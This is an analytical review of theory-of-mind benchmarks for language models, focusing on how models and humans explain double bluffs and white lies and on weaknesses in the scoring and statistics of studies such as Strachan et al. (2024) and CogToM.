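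These results are for models from 2023, and later models do much better on such stories. *CogToM* tested 22 models released up to late 2025, and most scores on the group of tasks that includes white lies, sarcasm and jokes were between 80 and 95 per cent.

Persuasion stories seem to be easy too. Two human annotators agreed on the answer to every persuasion item in the benchmark, and their answers matched GPT-5.1's 99 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5.1 wrote most of the items and supplied those answers. Questions are likely to be easy for the model that wrote them, especially if it wrote each story to fit the answer.

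Both benchmarks also contain a "persuasion story task", which is unrelated to Happé's persuasion stories. Its questions are about how a character should persuade someone. In one item, a girl wants to go to an amusement park and her father objects to the noise. The best reply is to show him that parks have become quieter, because this answers his objection, whereas telling him how much she wants to go does not. GPT-5.1's answers matched the annotators' only 83 per cent of the time, although the annotators again agreed with each other on every item. The model was apparently worse at choosing a good argument for a particular person than at explaining why someone had used a dishonest one.

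### White lies in conversation

A white lie is easy to spot in a short story, because the narrator says that the hat is ugly just before Peter praises it. Liu and colleagues wrote 100 conversations without a narrator, averaging about 33 turns each. The reader has to work out from the dialogue alone who knows what.

Each conversation is built around a lie, the truth and the real reason for the lie. Characters leave and come back, so they hear different parts. The liar and an accomplice know everything, an observer learns only the truth, and the target hears only the lie. While Pearl is out of the room, Jamey tells Marithza that he finds upscale restaurants expensive. When Pearl returns and suggests the new restaurant, he says he has to work.

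GPT-4o was poor at understanding white lies, so Liu and colleagues had it write each conversation in four steps so that it never had to plan the whole deception. They usually produced three or four versions of each later part and kept the best.

They tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, 12 people answered questions about 15 of the conversations. They were right 92 per cent of the time about whether the speaker's statement was true and 95 per cent of the time about why the speaker made it. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o scored about 71 per cent on the first question and 54 per cent on the second, both in multiple-choice form. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 58 and 75 per cent. No model answered both questions correctly for half or more of the lies.

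Extra reasoning helped some models and not others. DeepSeek-R1 did better than V3 on most types of question, but o1 did worse than GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and several generations have followed, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores still show which white lies were hard for the models tested.

The models did well on lies they could detect from general knowledge. Nearly all of them identified telling a child that Santa is real as false, and all of them gave the right reason in almost every case. Polite refusals like Jamey's were much harder. With step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right reason for half of these refusals and GPT-4o for a quarter. Having to work at the weekend is a plausible excuse, so to recognise the lie a model has to connect it with something Jamey said earlier to someone else.

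Liu and colleagues also varied how plainly the conversation contradicted the lie. If the lie is that someone has a reservation tonight, the conversation might reveal that there is no reservation, only that the speaker hasn't decided what to do tonight, or nothing about the evening. In the last case, the only clue is the speaker's wish to turn down an invitation without hurting anyone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with step-by-step prompting.

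| What the conversation reveals | GPT-4o: is it true? | GPT-4o: why say it? | DeepSeek-V3: is it true? | DeepSeek-V3: why say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that contradicts the lie | 79 | 56 | 79 | 88 |
| A fact that casts doubt on it | 70 | 59 | 52 | 67 |
| Only the motive | 61 | 43 | 35 | 65 |

Both models became worse at recognising the lie as the contradiction faded, especially DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are good at detecting lies through contradictions but struggle to infer them from motives. However, each of the three levels had only a few dozen conversations. Some lies don't work at every level, so the situations also differ somewhat between levels, and harder situations may explain some of the decline.

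The models did much worse when they had to explain the lie in their own words. DeepSeek-V3's score on the why-question fell from 75 per cent to between 26 and 36, and GPT-4o's from 54 to between 17 and 27. The ranges come from three automatic methods of matching a free answer to one of the original options. These methods could have matched a good answer in unusual words to the wrong option. Multiple choice clearly made the question easier, but the human participants answered only that version, so their scores might have fallen as well.

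### From white lies to truthful deception

Readers look for a motive behind a white lie because the statement is false. The prisoner and Mr Zhao say nothing false, so a model that looks for a motive only behind false statements could explain every white lie in a short story and still take both men to be sincere.

The results for DeepSeek-V3 suggest that this is a real possibility. It recognised 79 per cent of the lies that the conversation contradicted but only 35 per cent of those detectable only from the speaker's motive. The second group is the better guide to truthful deception, because both require the reader to start from what the speaker wants. It is still imperfect, because the reader of those conversations doesn't know the truth, whereas the reader of the stories about the prisoner and Mr Zhao knows it and has to see that the speaker is using it to deceive.

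Success on white lies is some evidence that a model can explain truthful deceptions. To explain why Peter praises the hat, a model has to connect his words with their effect on his aunt, and explaining a truthful deception requires the same kind of connection. A model that couldn't make it for Peter would be unlikely to make it for the prisoner. But a model that succeeds with Peter might still need a false statement to prompt it to make the connection.

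A small change to the hat story would help to settle this. Suppose Peter spares his aunt's feelings by telling her truthfully that he has never seen a hat like it, intending her to take this as a compliment. The characters and motive are the same as in the white lie, but the remark is now true. If a model explains the original story correctly but answers that Peter admires the hat in the new version, it was probably relying on the falsehood in the original.

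A model that passed this test might still fail the prisoner story, because neither version of Peter's compliment requires the reader to imagine a speaker who hopes that nobody will believe him. Both versions work only because Peter's aunt trusts him.

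## How the answers are asked for and scored

A researcher can ask whether the prisoner's answer was true, where the captors will search, or why he answered as he did, with or without a list of reasons to choose from. Some of these questions require much less understanding than others.

### Was it true?

The answer to the truth question is yes. The narrator states where the tanks are, so a reader only has to compare the prisoner's words with the narrator's and doesn't need to understand the prisoner's plan.

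A wrong answer to the truth question is more informative because it can expose two kinds of mistake. A reader who relies on the story's prediction that the prisoner "will certainly lie" and overlooks the facts will answer no. A reader who has got used to false remarks in the other stories may also answer no.

Asking the truth question first, as de Haan and colleagues did, can make the why-question easier, because a yes answer suggests that the statement isn't an ordinary lie.

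Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, left out the truth question. They gave GPT-4-Turbo all eight mental-state stories and eight physical ones in a single prompt and asked for answers of one or two sentences. A model could therefore mistake the prisoner's answer for a lie without having to say so.

Their prompt contained a different hint. The story about Simon and the paddle comes just before the prisoner story, and its question is why Jim will look in the cupboard when Simon has told him to look under the bed. The prompt therefore gave the model an example of a distrustful listener searching the other place before it had to explain the prisoner's answer. Van Duijn and colleagues avoided this by putting each story in a fresh prompt.

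### Where will the captors look?

The captors will look by the sea. A reader can predict this from the place the prisoner named and the captors' certainty that he will lie, without considering what the prisoner was thinking. A reader who believed that he had blurted out the truth in panic would make the same prediction, and one who guessed would be right half the time.

Asking where the prisoner expects his captors to look is better, but a reader could still get this right by assuming that he expects whatever is going to happen. A changed story could make his expectation differ from what happens. Suppose a spy has told the captors where the tanks are, without the prisoner knowing. The captors will search the mountains, but the prisoner still expects them to go to the sea. A reader who answered both questions correctly would be distinguishing the prisoner's expectation from the facts, which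 the original story never requires.

### Choosing from a list of reasons

*CogToM* turns the prisoner story into multiple choice. In its version, the Blue army captures a Red soldier, who says that the tanks are in the sea, and the Blue army goes to the mountains. One question is why it went there, and the correct option is that it believes prisoners always lie. Another question adds that the tanks really are in the sea and asks why the prisoner answered truthfully. The options are:

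- He felt that a truthful report would benefit him.
- He believed that he would benefit if the Blue army went to the sea.
- He believed that the Blue army would definitely not believe him.
- He was talking nonsense.

The third option is correct. Happé's readers have to notice that the prisoner told the truth, work out where the captors will go, and connect the two. Here, the scene describes the search and the question states that he told the truth, so the reader only has to recognise the connection in a list of options. The correct option is also the only one that mentions what the captors will believe. The first option is not clearly wrong, because the prisoner did think the truth would serve his purpose.

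The models reply with just a letter. *CogToM* asks each question five times with the options in different orders and averages the results, in case a model favours a particular position in the list. A model that always chose the third option would score about 25 per cent. Reordering the options doesn't help if their wording gives the answer away.

With multiple choice, nobody has to judge a vague answer. But a correct answer shows only that the model picked one explanation over three others, and it might not have produced that explanation without the options.

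### Marking an explanation

An open why-question shows whether the reader mentions the captors' disbelief without help. Mukherjee and Chang reprint White and colleagues' guide for scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2 points.

For the prisoner story, an answer earns two points if it says that the captors will disbelieve the prisoner and look in the other place, or that he realises they will. Naming the double bluff also earns two points. An answer earns one point if it gives only the outcome he wants, such as saving the tanks, or only his wish to mislead the captors. A motive that misses the point, such as fear, earns nothing.

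The five answers below are invented illustrations, scored by this guide.

| Invented answer | Points | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| "He knew they would think he was lying, so they would look by the sea." | 2 | It explains how the truth will mislead them |
| "It is a double bluff." | 2 | It names the double bluff |
| "To save his army." | 1 | It gives his aim but not how the answer achieves it |
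| "He was lying, to send them to the wrong place." | 1 | It mentions misleading them, although he wasn't lying |
| "He was scared of what they would do to him." | 0 | It gives a motive that misses the bluff |

The second answer scores as well as the first but contains no explanation. A person who uses the term unprompted probably knows what it means, but a language model could be repeating a label from its training text. Scorers could easily require an explanation by giving full marks only to answers that mention what the captors will believe.

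The answer "To save his army" nearly repeats the narrator, who has already said that the prisoner will want to save his army. It would explain an ordinary lie equally well. But a model that gives this answer may be able to explain the rest of the prisoner's reasoning. Van Duijn and colleagues told their models not to use many words, and a model that follows such an instruction may state only the prisoner's aim. Asking "How would that save his army?" afterward would show whether it understood more.

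The fourth answer gets the central fact of the story wrong. A strict rater might give it no points, but the guide's entry for the prisoner story doesn't mention factual errors. The entry for the story about greedy Brian and the sausages gives no points to factually incorrect answers. Adding that rule to the prisoner story would stop a reader from earning a point by mistaking the double bluff for a lie.

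Other researchers score the stories differently. Eddy reports that some studies give one point for a correct answer to each story. Another scheme Eddy describes also runs from 0 to 2, but an answer must refer to both thoughts and feelings to get full marks. Taken literally, the best answer in the table would get only one point under that scheme, because it mentions no feelings. Scores are therefore comparable only between studies that used the same scheme.

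De Haan and colleagues also gave up to two points. If a reasoning model displayed its reasoning, they marked that. Otherwise they marked the model's answer to a follow-up question. A model could also earn one point if it switched to or from the correct answer and gave a proper explanation when it did.

Displayed reasoning often contains several possible explanations. In one hide-and-seek story, some models considered the right explanation, a double bluff, but settled on another motive. A short answer would have given only that motive, so a rater would not have known that they had considered a double bluff. However, De Haan and colleagues cite evidence that models don't always include their true reasoning in what they display.

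### Full marks without a plan

The question about Simon is easier than the one about the prisoner because it states that Jim will look in the cupboard and asks only why. An answer earns two points if it mentions that Jim knows Simon lies, one if it says only that Simon is a big liar or that the paddle is really in the cupboard, and none if it says only that Jim has looked everywhere else.

The story's second sentence says that Jim knows Simon never tells the truth. A reader can copy this and get full marks without attributing any plan to Simon.

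Some researchers count both stories as double bluffs. If they add the two scores, a reader who answers "Jim knows that Simon lies" and "the prisoner wants to save his army" gets a double-bluff score of three out of four, or 75 per cent. Both answers are copied from the stories, and neither explains how anyone could deceive by telling the truth.

### Human raters and model raters

Researchers can check whether marking is consistent by having two raters mark the same answers independently. Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2016) did this in *Promoting Mentalizing in Pupils by Acting on Teachers*, a study of 46 ten-year-olds in Italy. The children answered questions about four Strange Stories, one of them a double bluff, at the start and end of a school year. Two raters marked a third of the answers. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.89 at the start of the year and 0.90 at the end.

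Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If the raters agree on a proportion *a* of the answers, and would agree on a proportion *c* by chance, then kappa is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Values near 0.9 are very high, but Valle and colleagues calculated kappa for all four stories together, so the raters may have agreed less often about the double bluff.

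In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and Llama3-70b to score answers from nine language models. They gave the two raters a reference answer to each question and told them to reply with 0 for incorrect, 1 for partial or 2 for full understanding. The printed instructions have fields for the question, the reference answer and the answer to be scored, but no separate field for the story.

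Li and colleagues rated agreement on each story as 100 per cent if the two raters gave the same mark, 50 per cent if they differed by one point, and 0 if they differed by two. They averaged these figures over the stories. The average was between 85.71 and 100 per cent for each of the nine models, and they concluded that the scores were valid.

These percentages fit a test of seven stories, although the paper's list of datasets gives the number as 11. With seven stories, a one-point difference on one story lowers the agreement to 92.86 per cent. Two such differences, or a two-point difference on one story, lower it to 85.71 per cent. The lowest agreement that Li and colleagues report could therefore occur if both raters gave a model full marks on six easy stories, but one gave its double-bluff answer 2 and the other gave it 0.

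Raters are also more likely to agree by chance when the stories are easy. Suppose two raters each give full marks to 90 per cent of the answers and no marks to the rest. If they assigned these marks at random, they would still agree 82 per cent of the time. An actual agreement of 86 per cent would then give a kappa of only 0.22.

Li and colleagues avoided kappa because they had too few answers for it to be reliable. If there were seven stories, that is reasonable for one model's seven answers, but the nine models gave 63 in total. They could have calculated kappa for all 63 and separately reported how often the raters agreed about the nine double-bluff answers.

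Two raters can also agree on a wrong mark. GPT-4 and Llama3-70b were among the nine models tested, so each marked its own answers as well as the other's. Mukherjee and Chang used GPT-4-Turbo to answer the questions and to mark the answers. A model that misunderstands a story may accept the same misunderstanding when marking. The marking guide reduces this risk because the rater can compare each answer with the guide's descriptions. But a rater that follows the guide closely will also repeat its mistakes, such as giving two points to "It is a double bluff".

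The best check would be to have people mark a sample of the double-bluff answers without seeing the model's marks. Ideally they wouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each answer, but they may be able to tell even with the names hidden. The human judges in *Beyond pass or fail* could tell people's answers from a model's more often than chance, though they found this harder with GPT-5 than with GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typing errors. A statistical model that used only such features identified the source with about 98 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5.

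A rater who recognises a model's style might assume that the model is reciting and mark it down for an answer that would earn a person full marks. A long answer could instead raise the model's score, because the guide gives credit for mentioning the right idea and has no general penalty for adding wrong ones.

### What one lost point does

Most of these tests contain only one or two double bluffs, so a mistake on one changes the double-bluff score a lot and the total very little. The table shows the effect for three sets of stories, assuming each story is worth two points and the reader gets full marks on everything else. For the set of eight, only the prisoner story counts as a double bluff here.

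| Set of stories | Double bluffs | Double-bluff score after losing one point | Total after losing one point | Total after losing every double-bluff point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Duijn and colleagues, 7 stories | 1 | 50% | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| White and colleagues, 8 stories | 1 | 50% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Happé, 24 stories | 2 | 75% | 97.9% | 91.7% |

A reader who understood no double bluffs at all could therefore score over 90 per cent on Happé's full test.

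De Haan and colleagues' results show the same effect. One model scored 0.83 on double bluffs and another scored 0.67, which is consistent with losing one and two points out of six. Both got full marks on the other six types of story, so their averages over all seven types are 0.98 and 0.95. The models look almost equally good overall, although one lost twice as many points on double bluffs. But the difference is only one point, which is too little to show that either model understands double bluffs better.

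An average score also doesn't show which stories a model lost points on. In Mukherjee and Chang's study, which reports only the averages for each group of stories, GPT-4-Turbo averaged 1.955 out of 2 on the eight mental-state stories when it had no extra instructions. That is a total loss of 0.36 points per test. Its average on the prisoner story could therefore be anywhere from 1.64, if it lost all of those points there, to 2, if it lost none there.

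For some tests, even the double bluff's share of the total score is unclear. Valle and colleagues give a maximum score of 18 for their four stories. The four why-questions are worth two points each, or eight in total. The comprehension questions are worth one point each, and the description could mean there are either four or six of them, so the maximum should be 12 or 14.

Repeating a test doesn't make up for having too few stories. Mukherjee and Chang ran their test 250 times, which gives a good estimate of how reliably GPT-4-Turbo answers those questions. But all 250 answers about the prisoner concern the same story, and a model that had memorised an explanation could give it every time.

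A model that could explain 70 per cent of all double bluffs would have a 70 per cent chance of explaining one story chosen at random, a 49 per cent chance of explaining two, and a less than 3 per cent chance of explaining all ten in a set of ten. Using ten stories would therefore probably reveal a weakness that one or two could easily miss.

*CogToM* has at least 54 stories for each of its tasks, including the double bluff, so one mistake matters much less. But these stories are less independent than the calculation assumes. GPT-5.1 generated most of them from a small set of examples, and the questions all keep the same form. A model might get nearly all of them right by learning to choose the option about disbelief whenever a question asks why someone answered truthfully.

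## How people and GPT-4 compare on the Strange Stories

In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher than people on the Strange Stories. What this result means for double bluffs depends partly on how well people explain them.

### Happé's groups

Happé divided her autistic participants into those who failed false-belief tests, those who passed only first-order tests, and those who also passed second-order tests. She compared them with people with learning disabilities, typically developing children, and adults. According to Romero-Munguía, the group that passed second-order tests was 17.7 years old on average and had an average verbal IQ of 95.8. The typically developing children were 8.6 years old on average.

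In general, participants who did better on false-belief tests explained the stories better. But even those who passed second-order tests gave fewer correct explanations in terms of thoughts and feelings than the control groups.

The double bluffs did not fit this pattern, because participants who had failed every false-belief test explained them correctly as often as those who had passed first-order tests. Romero-Munguía concludes that understanding a double bluff doesn't seem to depend on how well a person does on theory-of-mind tests. The double bluffs may instead have been too hard for both groups. Predicting where Sally will look in the Sally-Anne task may not help much with understanding a prisoner who knows that his captors think he will lie. Each participant also read only two double bluffs, so a small difference between the groups would have been hard to detect.

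Romero-Munguía's second argument is about how many mental states a reader has to nest. To understand the prisoner, a reader has to grasp that he knows his captors think he will lie. To understand a child who pretends to like a present, a reader has to grasp that she knows her parents will be sad if she doesn't want it. The two look about equally complicated, yet the autistic participants found the white lie easier. If they are, nesting alone can't explain why double bluffs are hard. But the prisoner story requires a further step, because the reader has to work out what the captors will conclude once they reject his answer, whereas the parents only have to believe what they hear.

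Happé's control adults probably had higher IQs than her autistic participants. Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen avoided this problem by matching their groups for age and IQ. Their autistic participants were about 31 on average and those with Asperger syndrome about 28, and both groups had average verbal IQs near 110. These adults did as well as the controls on stories that didn't involve mental states, but worse on the Strange Stories, and they made the most errors on the double bluffs. They often mentioned thoughts or feelings that didn't fit the situation, because they tended to focus on the remark in isolation. This would be especially unhelpful in the prisoner story, where "They are in the mountains" is an honest answer by itself and is puzzling only because of the war.

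### Children, students and older adults

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Mind Development in School-Aged Left-Behind Children in Rural China*, cite earlier studies as showing that eight-year-olds can understand double bluffs, lies, white lies, irony and persuasion. Their own results suggest that many children of that age and older still find such stories difficult. They read five stories, one of each type, to 213 children in Hubei province aged between 7 and 13. Children who lived with both parents averaged 5.03 points out of 10, and those with a parent working away from home averaged 4.47. The study gives only the total for the five stories, so it doesn't show how well the children explained the double bluff.

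Hao and Liu used the same five types of story but analysed each type separately. They tested 48 children aged 8 to 10, 45 adolescents aged 13 to 15, 62 university students and 49 adults in their sixties or just past 70. An experimenter read each story aloud while the participant looked at the text and a picture, so nobody had to rely on memory. The table shows the share of variation in each score that age group accounted for.

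| Story | Variation explained by age group | Which groups differed |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 5.3% | Older adults scored below students |
| White lie | 2.4%, not significant | None |
| Double bluff | 4.8% | Children scored below students, but only marginally |
| Irony | 11.4% | Students scored above every other group, though only marginally above adolescents and older adults did worse than students |
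| Persuasion | 4.7% | No particular pair |

The children scored lower than the students on the double-bluff story, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.061). With one story and 48 children, this is weak evidence either way, but it is consistent with many children aged eight to ten being able to explain the prisoner's answer and some still being unable to. Scores rose from childhood to early adulthood and were lower again among the older adults. The later drop may be due to education rather than age, since all the younger adults were at university and 22 of the 49 older adults had not gone beyond junior high school.

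Two raters marked a fifth of the participants' answers, and their agreement on the double bluff was high (a kappa of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the white lie and 0.82 for persuasion), so disagreement between raters doesn't explain these results. In the Hubei study, the kappa for the double bluff was 0.91.

The age groups did not differ significantly overall on white lies, which suggests that children master them earlier than double bluffs. The results for persuasion look much like those for the double bluff. But Hao and Liu compared age groups on each story and did not test whether one story was harder than another.

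In Xia and colleagues' study, 101 healthy adults aged 19 to 27 averaged 1.57 on two double-bluff stories and 2.97 on two white-lie stories. Both scales supposedly ran from 0 to 4, so the adults would have earned 39 per cent of the marks for double bluffs and 74 per cent for white lies.

These figures are hard to believe. The same adults averaged only 2.13 out of 4 on second-order false beliefs, which most children understand by the age of nine or ten. Their double-bluff scores also averaged 1.57 with a standard deviation of only 0.48, so no more than about ten of the 101 adults could have scored 3 or 4. If the real maximum was 2, their average was a more plausible 79 per cent, but then the double bluffs and white lies were scored on different scales and their averages can't be compared. In any case, the speaker in these "double bluffs" gives a false direction, so the scores don't measure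 whether people understand deception by telling the truth.

The best evidence that double bluffs are unusually hard therefore comes from autistic adults. Other adults seem to find double bluffs somewhat harder than white lies, but none of these studies has shown that they find them harder than persuasion stories. Happé's ten control adults never misjudged a character's state of mind, so able adults who take care can get full marks.

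### GPT-4 against fifty people

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared people with three models: GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, whose weights anyone can download. The five tests were the Strange Stories and tests of false beliefs, irony, indirect hints and faux pas, in which a speaker unknowingly says something hurtful.

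Fifty people took the Strange Stories test. *Stunning AI discovery* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the researchers recruited them online through Prolific. Each person explained eight published stories, for a total of 400 answers. Each model went through the same eight stories in 15 separate chats, for a total of 120 answers. Within a chat, the earlier stories and answers remained in the model's context.

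The researchers also wrote new stories with the same logic and structure as the published ones but different details, in case the originals were in the models' training data.

Answers scored 0 for a failure, 0.5 for a partial success and 1 for a full success. In the story about Simon and the stolen paddle, for example, an answer fails if it says that Jim won't look in the cupboard because Simon told him the paddle was under the bed. It partially succeeds if it says that Jim can't trust Simon and so needs to check both places. It fully succeeds if it explains that Jim knows Simon always lies and therefore concludes that the opposite of what he says is true.

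This rule is stricter than White and colleagues' guide, which gives full marks to any answer that mentions Jim's knowledge that Simon lies. It requires the reader to connect that knowledge with where Jim looks. In the prisoner story, it would require the reader to connect the captors' distrust with where they will search.

GPT-4 scored higher than people and LLaMA2-70B scored lower, as the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum also reported. GPT-3.5 scored about the same as people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest version of LLaMA2, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored about 0.25 higher than the version with 13 billion and 0.31 higher than the one with 7 billion. A difference of 0.25 equals four points out of 16 on the usual scale.

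Cristina Becchio, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that before the study the whole team had expected the models to fail. GPT-4's score is now mainly of historical interest because later models score near the maximum on these stories.

"Above people" here means above the typical participant. The comparison is between 15 runs of one model and 50 people, and GPT-4 could at best have tied with anyone who got full marks. A model that gives nearly the same good answers every time can beat the average of a mixed group without explaining any story better than the most careful people in it.

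### What the total says about double bluffs

Strachan and colleagues' supplement plots an average for each story but doesn't sort the stories by type or give the number of double bluffs. The eight stories probably come from the set that White and colleagues used, since the number matches and both sets include the story about Simon's paddle. If so, only the prisoner story is a strict double bluff, and it contributed 50 human answers and 15 from each model.

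A model could then outscore people overall without understanding double bluffs. Suppose people average 1.7 points out of 2 on each of the eight stories, for a total of 13.6 out of 16. A model that gets full marks on seven stories and zero on the prisoner story, the only one that requires the reader to see how the truth can deceive, would score 14. GPT-4's higher total therefore doesn't show how well it understands double bluffs.

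For each test, the researchers measured how much the average score varied from item to item by dividing the standard deviation of the item averages by their mean. If GPT-4 had got full marks on seven stories and nothing on the eighth, this figure would have been about 0.4. The supplement describes GPT-4's variation as low on every test except faux pas, so GPT-4 very probably did not fail the prisoner story every time.

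Performance varied more between stories for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, which did much worse on some stories than on others. The double bluff may have been one of the harder stories. The supplement reports no systematic tendency for people and models to fail on the same items.

People's scores also varied little between stories. That rules out a very low average on the prisoner story, but not a moderately lower one. If people averaged 90 per cent on the other seven stories and 75 per cent on the prisoner story, the variation would be only 0.06.

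If all 15 of GPT-4's answers to the prisoner story earned full marks, its true success rate on that story could still be as low as 82 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Because this rate would apply to only one published story, it would not establish how well GPT-4 understands double bluffs in general.

Readers should be able to calculate the missing figure, because Strachan and colleagues put the story texts and the marked answers in an open online archive.

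### What the referees objected to

Three referees read the first version in 2023, and the journal published their comments and the researchers' replies as *Peer Review Information*. None of the referees objected to the Strange Stories in particular, but several of their general objections apply to that test.

The second referee saw little value in showing that GPT-4 could pass tests that had been in print for decades. A child who correctly multiplies 241 by 3,728 in a surprise quiz probably knows how to multiply, since the child is unlikely to have seen that problem before. But a model may only be repeating the answer if its training data contained the problem and its solution 10,000 times. A test can therefore be reliable for people and still be, in the referee's words, "the lowest bar to clear" for a model.

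The researchers replied that these tests had reliably measured people's social understanding, and that claims about models had too often relied on a single test or even a single item. They also said success was not guaranteed, since GPT-4 did badly on the faux pas test. They pointed to their new stories and to the irony test, which was not available online where a model could have seen it.

The reply about reliability doesn't really answer the objection, because a test's record with people depends on their not having memorised it. The new stories are a better answer, but they kept the logic and structure of the old ones. The referee had complained that the new false-belief stories followed the familiar pattern too closely. The same complaint could apply to a new double bluff in which a speaker again tells the truth to a hearer who is certain the speaker will lie.

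In response, the researchers wrote versions of the false-belief and faux pas stories with changes that could alter the right answer. They did not do this for the Strange Stories, although the faux pas results show why such versions matter.

LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original faux pas test, where the correct answer to the main question was always that the speaker didn't know an important fact. In one of the altered stories, Amanda meets Michael, who was once a shy boy in her English class who wrote poetry. In the faux pas version, she tells him that she hopes the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming. In another version, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she knows who he is. In a neutral version, she asks where the bar is. People and both GPT models gave different answers to the three versions, as they should. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the version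 that implied knowledge from the neutral one. Its high score on the original test probably came at least partly from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

A model could similarly answer every Strange Story by saying that the speaker wanted to mislead someone. It would earn some credit on the prisoner story, and the original test would not reveal that it gave this answer regardless of the facts.

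The first referee asked why the models answered all the stories in one chat, when a new chat for each would have been cleaner. The researchers replied that they kept the stories together so the test would still cover everything it was designed to measure. But a model might pick up a pattern from the earlier stories, and GPT-3.5 did score higher on later Strange Stories than on earlier ones.

To find out why GPT-3.5 did better on later stories, the researchers gave it the stories again in random order, and the improvement disappeared. The early stories had apparently been harder for GPT-3.5, and it had not learned as it went along. GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B showed no significant effect of story position in the original order.

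The referees disagreed about what the study as a whole had shown. The revisions persuaded the first referee, who nevertheless thought the tests had limitations and welcomed the study as a reason to develop better ones. The second recommended against publication before and after the revisions, partly because newer and harder tests had produced much less favourable results. The third thought the study had conclusively demonstrated human-level theory of mind in GPT-4.

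### Why people lose points

Healthy adults can explain these stories, but the 50 participants scored below GPT-4, possibly because they wrote short answers. Someone paid to complete an online study may fully understand the bluff but write only "to save his army". GPT-4 tends to write longer answers, which may have helped its score.

Brevity probably isn't the whole explanation. Short but sensible answers should often count as partial successes, but Strachan and colleagues found few partial successes in any group, with the most from LLaMA2-70B. Some very short answers may still have counted as failures if they gave the rater too little to judge.

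Inattention is another possibility, and the altered false-belief stories give some evidence for it. Adults almost never fail the standard version. In one alteration, John leaves a cat on a basket, and Mark moves it onto a box while John is away. When John returns, he looks around the room, where the cat is in plain view. The obvious answer is that he will look on the box, but people often answered that he would look on the basket, where he had left it. They made the same mistake when the containers were transparent. Fatigue from a long test can't explain the errors, because each of the roughly 750 participants answered only one story.

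Perhaps these readers recognised a familiar kind of story and stopped paying attention to the details. A hurried reader could also mistake the prisoner's answer for an ordinary lie, which would be a failure of reading and not necessarily of theory of mind.

People also lose points when they understand a question differently from the researcher. In the faux pas test, the first question was whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have. A sizeable minority took this as a question about blame rather than tact, and answered no because they thought a speaker who didn't know the facts had done nothing wrong. Many of them could still point to the hurtful remark and recognised that the speaker hadn't known.

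On one faux pas story, about a man who is offered an apple pie he doesn't like, only 78 per cent of people gave the expected answer. The first referee's reading matched the model's. People could similarly give an unexpected answer to "Why did the prisoner say that?" They might reasonably take it as a question about the prisoner's goal and answer that he wanted to protect his comrades, without thinking they needed to explain his method.

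Finally, some people may not see the bluff. They would do worse on the prisoner story than on the others, whereas people who read hurriedly or write little should lose points throughout the test. The low variation between stories suggests that most of the lost points had general causes, such as hurried reading or short answers. The results would still fit if the prisoner story were moderately harder than the others, or if a few participants missed the bluff completely.

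Part of GPT-4's lead may come from its longer and more consistent answers rather than a better understanding of why the characters spoke as they did. Asking people how the prisoner's answer would save his army would help to separate these explanations.

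## How models do on the double bluff taken alone

Strachan and colleagues' published totals don't show how well GPT-4 explained the prisoner's answer. Four other studies examined double bluffs separately, at least in part.

| Study | Newest models tested | Double-bluff stories | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Duijn and colleagues | Spring 2023 | 3 | Answer the truth question and explain the remark |
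| Li and colleagues | 2024 | 1 | Explain the remark in a paragraph |
| De Haan and colleagues | August 2025 | 3 | Answer the truth question and explain the remark |
| *CogToM* | Late 2025 | 103 | Choose from four options |

Li and colleagues took their stories from van Duijn and colleagues, and de Haan and colleagues reused the same set of tests. The three studies therefore probably share at least one double bluff, so their results are not independent.

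### Eleven models and 37 children

In late spring 2023, van Duijn and colleagues tested 11 models, four base and seven instruction-tuned, ranging from Falcon, with 7 billion parameters, to GPT-4. For comparison, 37 children aged 7 and 8 at two schools in the Netherlands read the stories on a screen and typed their answers. The researchers put the seven types of story in order of difficulty: a lie, pretend play, a practical joke, a white lie, a misunderstanding, a sarcastic remark and finally a double bluff.

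The models received three versions of each story: the original, one with only details such as names and objects changed, and a completely new scenario with the same kind of remark. Each of the three double bluffs was worth three points, one for the truth question and up to two for the explanation. A model that recognised that the speaker was telling the truth, but thought he did so out of fear, would get one of the three points.

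GPT-4 came close to full marks on every type. If it had failed to explain one of the three double bluffs, it would have scored at most seven of the nine points for them, or 78 per cent, so it probably gave at least a partial explanation of all three.

The children's scores fell as the stories became harder, while most models' scores fell less. Every model except the smallest overtook the children at some point in the series. Most base models did worse than the children on most stories but better on the hardest ones.

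It would be surprising if a model that couldn't explain a child's lie could explain a double bluff. The truth question may explain part of this result. The correct answer is yes for a double bluff like the prisoner's, but no for a lie, a white lie or a joke. A model that tended to answer yes would gain a point on the double bluff and lose one on most of the easier stories. This can't be the whole explanation if the base models also scored higher than the children on sarcasm, where the correct answer is no. Van Duijn and colleagues also found that models that did badly on closed questions did badly on open ones, though they compared averages over all their tests, not scores on the double bluff alone.

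Beating these children was also easier than it sounds. They averaged only 45 per cent on the first-order Sally-Anne task, which most children can pass well before the age of seven. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the children had to explain their answers, and that reading and typing on a screen made the test harder. Some of the children who did badly on the double bluff may have understood more than their typed answers showed.

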